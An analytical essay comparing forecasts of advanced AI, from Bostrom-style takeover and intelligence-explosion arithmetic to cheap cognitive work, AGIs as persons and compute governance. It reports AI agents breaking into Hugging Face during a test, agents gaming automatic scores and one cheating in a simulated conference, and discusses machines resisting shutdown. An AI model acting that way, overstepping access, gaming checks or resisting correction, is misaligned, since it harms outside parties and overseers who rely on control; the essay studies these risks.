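The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Thorstad finds three main claims in it. The first is that self-improving AI quickly becomes superintelligent, which gives one project a decisive lead over everyone else. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that a machine can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. The third, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. In Bostrom's standard example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people.

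The same power could do enormous good. Kurzweil expects it to end poverty, pollution and perhaps death, and Chalmers considers a future in which people live on as digital copies of themselves. Yudkowsky was once optimistic enough to found MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, to bring the singularity about sooner, but he now argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone.

Both the hope and the fear depend on machines becoming far more capable than people. Intelligence need not rise in proportion to computing power for that to happen, because people or earlier machines can supply the ideas that hardware lacks. On *If Anyone Builds It*, their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that more hardware will not always make AI smarter and that greater intelligence does not always bring greater power. They see no reason for these complications to stop AI near the human level.

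The claim about a decisive lead depends on fast growth. Suppose two projects follow the same path, six months apart. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is 19% more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's model, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Slower growth would give rivals time to catch up and governments time to respond.

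Heylighen rejects the claims about goals, arguing that animals evolved a drive to survive because those without one died out, whereas a language model has no such drive and takes its goals from the user's prompt. He also argues that a model absorbs human values from human writing, so its values are not independent of its intelligence. These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot has a hidden goal of ruling the world. They are less reassuring about agents, because a user can give an agent a goal, and resisting interference may help achieve it even if the agent has no drive to survive.

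Genewein and colleagues mention theoretical methods for making an agent accept correction or remain indifferent to interruption, but nobody has turned these into practical guarantees for the most capable systems. Developers could instead build an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, but even one that aims only to predict accurately has an incentive to steer its users towards questions with more predictable answers. Companies also have a financial reason to prefer agents that need little supervision.

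### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI is likely to compress a century of technological progress into ten years. Their main calculation is based on the amount of research labour, so it does not require any single machine to be cleverer than a person.

They start from the point at which AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. On the trends they describe, better efficiency lets the same chips run ten times as many AI researchers each year, and the supply of chips for running them grows 2.5-fold a year. AI research effort therefore grows 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%.

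MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in ten years would need total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, because extra researchers duplicate one another's work and new ideas get harder to find. In their conservative case, efficiency grows 2.5-fold and the computing power for running AI doubles each year. Together these give fivefold growth a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade, which they calculate would bring more than three centuries of progress. To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which the conservative case still easily meets.

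The conservative case assumes that training runs stop growing but that the world keeps adding chips. A summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, *preparing for the intelligence explosion*, claims that the result holds even if the scaling of compute "completely stops". Without new chips, research effort would grow only 2.5-fold a year, or about 9,500-fold in ten years, slightly less than the 10,000-fold requirement. Growth could be even slower, because some of the efficiency gains may depend on larger training runs.

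MacAskill and Moorhouse also answer the objection about experiments by saying that average progress matters. Even if medicine stood still, mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments could make up for it. This is true of an average, but the average depends on how the fields are weighted. With equal weights, two centuries of progress in mathematics and none in medicine would average one century, though it would not feel like that to someone waiting for a cure.

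A more basic objection is that AIs doing research might be unable to supply new concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the abstraction barrier. They imagine a language model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. This model seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity without ideas such as calculus and universal gravitation. If today's models have the same weakness, millions of copies would quickly exhaust existing ideas and then slow down. They might still achieve a great deal first, since nobody knows how much we could discover with the concepts we have.

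The argument therefore depends on AI that can replace human researchers, including their judgement about which ideas to pursue. If no existing system can do this, developers may have to cross a threshold first. After that, the weak version of the scaling thesis is enough. Progress does not have to be proportional to computing power, because in this calculation 600 times the research effort brings only ten times the usual progress.

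A decade like this could be dangerous even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the problem to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

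### Cheap and plentiful cognitive work

Genewein and colleagues describe a less dramatic future, which they call cognitive industrialisation. Mental work that today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity, and customers can easily switch between suppliers. They compare this to how machines industrialised physical work.

At recent rates of improvement in chips and software, the computing cost of a fixed job falls about 4.5-fold a year (1.5 × 3), rounded down to four. The table starts with a job that costs $1 billion today, and its last column shows what would happen if software stopped improving.

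| Years from now | Cost with a fourfold fall each year | Cost if only hardware improves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2 | $62.5 million | $444 million |
| 6 | $244,000 | $88 million |
| 8 | $15,300 | $39 million |
| 10 | $954 | $17 million |

Most of the saving comes from software. The fourfold rate may be too low, since Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. Some of that fall comes from competition between sellers, which cannot push prices below costs for long.

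This forecast does not depend on the proportional, threshold or weak version of the scaling thesis, because the quality of the work stays the same throughout. Even if no future AI were more capable than today's, existing models would get cheaper to run as chips and software improved. The forecast requires only that those improvements continue, that suppliers pass on the savings, and that customers have plenty of work that today's AI does well.

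Human labour could keep a project's total cost much higher than the cost of its computing. If a project needs $1 billion of computing and $10 million of human checking today, it will still cost about $10 million after ten years, mostly for the checking. Genewein and colleagues expect tasks that need human labour to become bottlenecks, which would put more pressure on companies to automate them.

Prices may also fall less for the most valuable work if that work needs the newest and largest models. This is especially likely when people compete. For example, cheap AI helps attackers look for weaknesses in software, so defenders have to use more AI too.

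### Large risks from speed and numbers alone

If AI made dangerous knowledge easy to obtain, the number of people who could use it might matter more than how intelligent any machine was. Suppose each person who can make a deadly virus has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year. The yearly chance of a release is about 0.01% with 100 such people and 63% with a million. Knowledge alone would not create a million such people, because making a virus also takes materials and laboratory skill, but cyberattacks have fewer physical barriers.

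In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This did not require superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues think such incidents are unlikely to be isolated bugs. They describe a pattern in which groups of agents have a goal, an automatic score and a lot of computing power. When ordinary approaches fail, the agents coordinate and act in ways that the scoring system's designers did not anticipate.

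Large groups may also help expose bad behaviour. In a simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, one agent discovered a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the study think these agents could have contained the problem if they had been able to punish the cheats.

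Large numbers of machines could also remove an old limit on tyranny. Even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who may refuse to obey. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a dictator with loyal AI officials and robot soldiers would no longer depend on human supporters. Machines with roughly human abilities could do most of this work.

Speed and numbers alone can therefore create very large risks. It is harder to show that they could cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of causing one.

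MacAskill and Moorhouse expect future arsenals to be much larger if robots can build factories that build more robots. This growth depends on machines that can do physical work, which abundant machine reasoning alone does not provide.

### AGIs as persons

Deutsch, by contrast, believes that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans, according to the interviewer in *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk*. If people are universal explainers, a true AGI would be one too, and he would consider it a person.

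On this view, there is no threshold above the human level, and safety depends on people adding the same hardware to themselves that AGIs have. This would keep people safe only if the upgrades arrived in time and were widely affordable, and if AGIs learned to live with others and correct their moral mistakes about as well as people do.

Even if AGIs were no more dangerous than people, that would not be very reassuring, since people have started two world wars. An ambitious AGI might not need to persuade others to help, as a person does, because it could copy itself. Part of the interview is about whether AGIs present the same problem as teenagers. Most parents cope with a teenager, but an AGI could think a thousand times as fast as the people responsible for it and have copies in every data centre.

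If AGIs were persons, we would also have duties towards them. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how society should weigh the interests of thousands of nearly identical digital minds, and which preferences we may give a being we create. They worry that companies will train AI to say it wants to serve, whether or not it has feelings. Copying would also create a political problem, because if every copy could vote, whoever could afford the most chips might win every election.

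### Gradual change

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet. Both transformed society, so a "normal" technology can still be important. The paper rejects the idea that AI is like a separate species that will either save us or destroy us.

A review in Jotwell explains why they expect the change to be slow. Building a better language model is an invention. Someone then has to turn it into a useful product, such as a tool for legal research, and persuade law firms to adopt it. More computing power can speed up invention, but a law firm still has to test the tool, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

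According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the main disagreement is over whether capability leads to power. People who fear superintelligence expect more capable machines to become more powerful almost automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor think this depends on institutions, incentives and regulation. Their forecast could therefore hold even if the proportional version of the scaling thesis were true, because a machine a thousand times as capable would have little effect if nobody let it act.

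Slow adoption protects people best when they can choose whether to use a technology. It does little to protect them from attacks. Hugging Face, for example, had not chosen to use the agents that broke into it. US-China competition and the profit motive may speed up adoption. At Anthropic, where the developers of AI also use it, Claude already writes most of the code.

*ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. A slow start is consistent with both forecasts. For example, if AI does 0.1% of the world's office work and its share doubles every year, it does only 13% after seven years but could do all of it three years later.

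### Thorstad on urgency and priorities

If an intelligence explosion is unlikely, it is harder to argue that AI catastrophe is the most important long-term risk, though Thorstad does not rank the long-term risks himself. He says that the singularity hypothesis has influenced effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Through that movement, it helped shift donations from global health and development towards preventing existential catastrophes.

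Slower growth makes it less likely that one machine or project will take control of the world before others can respond. Less powerful machines also need a specific way to cause a permanent catastrophe. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about AI risk, points to means such as hacking, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad replies that nobody has yet shown in enough detail how these would destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.

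A more distant danger is also less urgent. Safety methods for older, logic-based expert systems might be useless for today's neural networks, and current methods might be equally useless for future AI. Later generations may know more and have more money to spend on the problem.

The argument about urgency depends on when AI becomes dangerous, which is separate from how fast it improves afterwards. Machines could begin to improve slowly within a few years, or explosively a century from now. The Hugging Face attack shows that researchers can already study some problems of control in existing systems.

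AI's rank among catastrophic risks depends on the other risks as well as on how likely explosive growth is. Suppose doubts about explosive growth reduce the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 1%. AI would still rank above an equally bad and equally preventable risk with a 0.1% chance, but below one with a 2% chance.

### What each outcome requires

| Claimed outcome | Scaling thesis | Goals | Access | Power |
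|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines decide humanity's fate | Ability rises far above ours, but need not be proportional to compute | The machines' goals decide whether the result is good or bad | One project, or a group of machines acting together, gets far ahead | Ability brings control over the physical world |
| A century of progress in a decade | The weak version, once AI can replace researchers | Owners use much of their AI for research | Researchers have enough chips and equipment | Discoveries become working technologies |
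| Cheap cognitive work | No version, only falling costs | No special goals | Suppliers pass on the savings | No machine needs power over people |
| AGIs as persons, no more dangerous than people | No threshold exists above the human level | AGIs learn and correct their values as people do | People get the same upgrades in time | No AGI takes control through speed or copying |
| Gradual change | Any version could be true | Institutions have reasons to be careful | Adoption stays slow | Ability alone does not bring power |
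| AI catastrophe becomes less of a priority | The weak version may be true, but growth is not explosive | Goals may still be harmful | Rivals and governments have time to respond | Machines cannot easily cause permanent catastrophe |

None of these outcomes requires general intelligence to scale in proportion to computing power. That proportionality matters more for deciding who would benefit from AI and how much a limit on computing power would achieve.

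### Computing power as political power

If an AI's ability rises with computing power, whoever owns the most chips has the most capable AI. Suppose one company has ten times as much computing power as its rival. If each tenfold increase adds one point of ability, the company is only a point ahead, and its rival might catch up with a better algorithm. If research output is instead proportional to computing power, the company does ten times as much research as its rival. Even if intelligence rises slowly with computing power, the company can run ten times as many copies of its AI.

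A lead could then grow, because profits from AI can pay for more chips, which can earn more profits. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that if AI replaces most workers, income will go mainly to people who own capital and land, and others will find it hard to regain influence through work. Countries or companies with an early lead could also buy scarce minerals and sites for power stations before others understood their value.

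Thorstad discusses windfall clauses, under which technology companies would have to redistribute profits above a certain level. He considers them among the most important policies if the singularity hypothesis is true, and less urgent if growth is slow.

Cheap cognitive work could spread power more widely. If many suppliers offer equally good AI, none can charge much for it, and customers get most of the benefit. But power will spread this way only if older AI is good enough for what people need. A small company with last year's model may still lose to a rival with a much better one.

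El Louadi considers the concentration of computing power a real danger today, and thinks that talk of superintelligence distracts from it. He cites a claim by Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, that four firms control 90% of computing power, though such figures depend on which computers are counted. In 2025, before the Hugging Face attack, he classed misaligned superintelligence as speculative. The attack does not refute him, because the agents were not superintelligent. But concentrated computing power becomes more dangerous if its owners cannot control the agents that run on it.

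Governments can also slow AI down by limiting computing power. A program can cross a border in seconds, but a large data centre needs many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. At tenfold growth a year, effective compute rises a thousandfold in three years. If the supply of chips stopped growing and software kept getting three times as efficient each year, the same rise would take more than six years, and probably longer still, since some software gains depend on larger training runs. A limit would slow progress more if ability depended mainly on hardware than if it depended mainly on new ideas.

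Genewein and colleagues include compute thresholds among the rules that governments have adopted or are developing. If software becomes more efficient, governments would have to keep lowering these thresholds to cover models of the same ability. Suppose a law covers only models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, after four years developers can reach the same ability with about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the threshold.

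A limit on training would also leave developers free to run more copies of existing models. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, training compute doesn't grow, yet research effort still grows ten-million-fold. To prevent a century of progress in a decade, governments would probably have to restrict the chips that run AI as well as those that train it.

Any such limit could delay advances in medicine, and developers might move to countries with weaker rules. Genewein and colleagues also cite the argument that military and economic competition favours states that adopt powerful technologies, whatever the effects on people's welfare. They think a serious accident could still make voters and governments willing to accept a slowdown.

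Limits could concentrate power further if governments exempted themselves or a few favoured companies. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries, with many groups able to use the best AI. That would make a monopoly less likely, but it would also give more people access to dangerous abilities.
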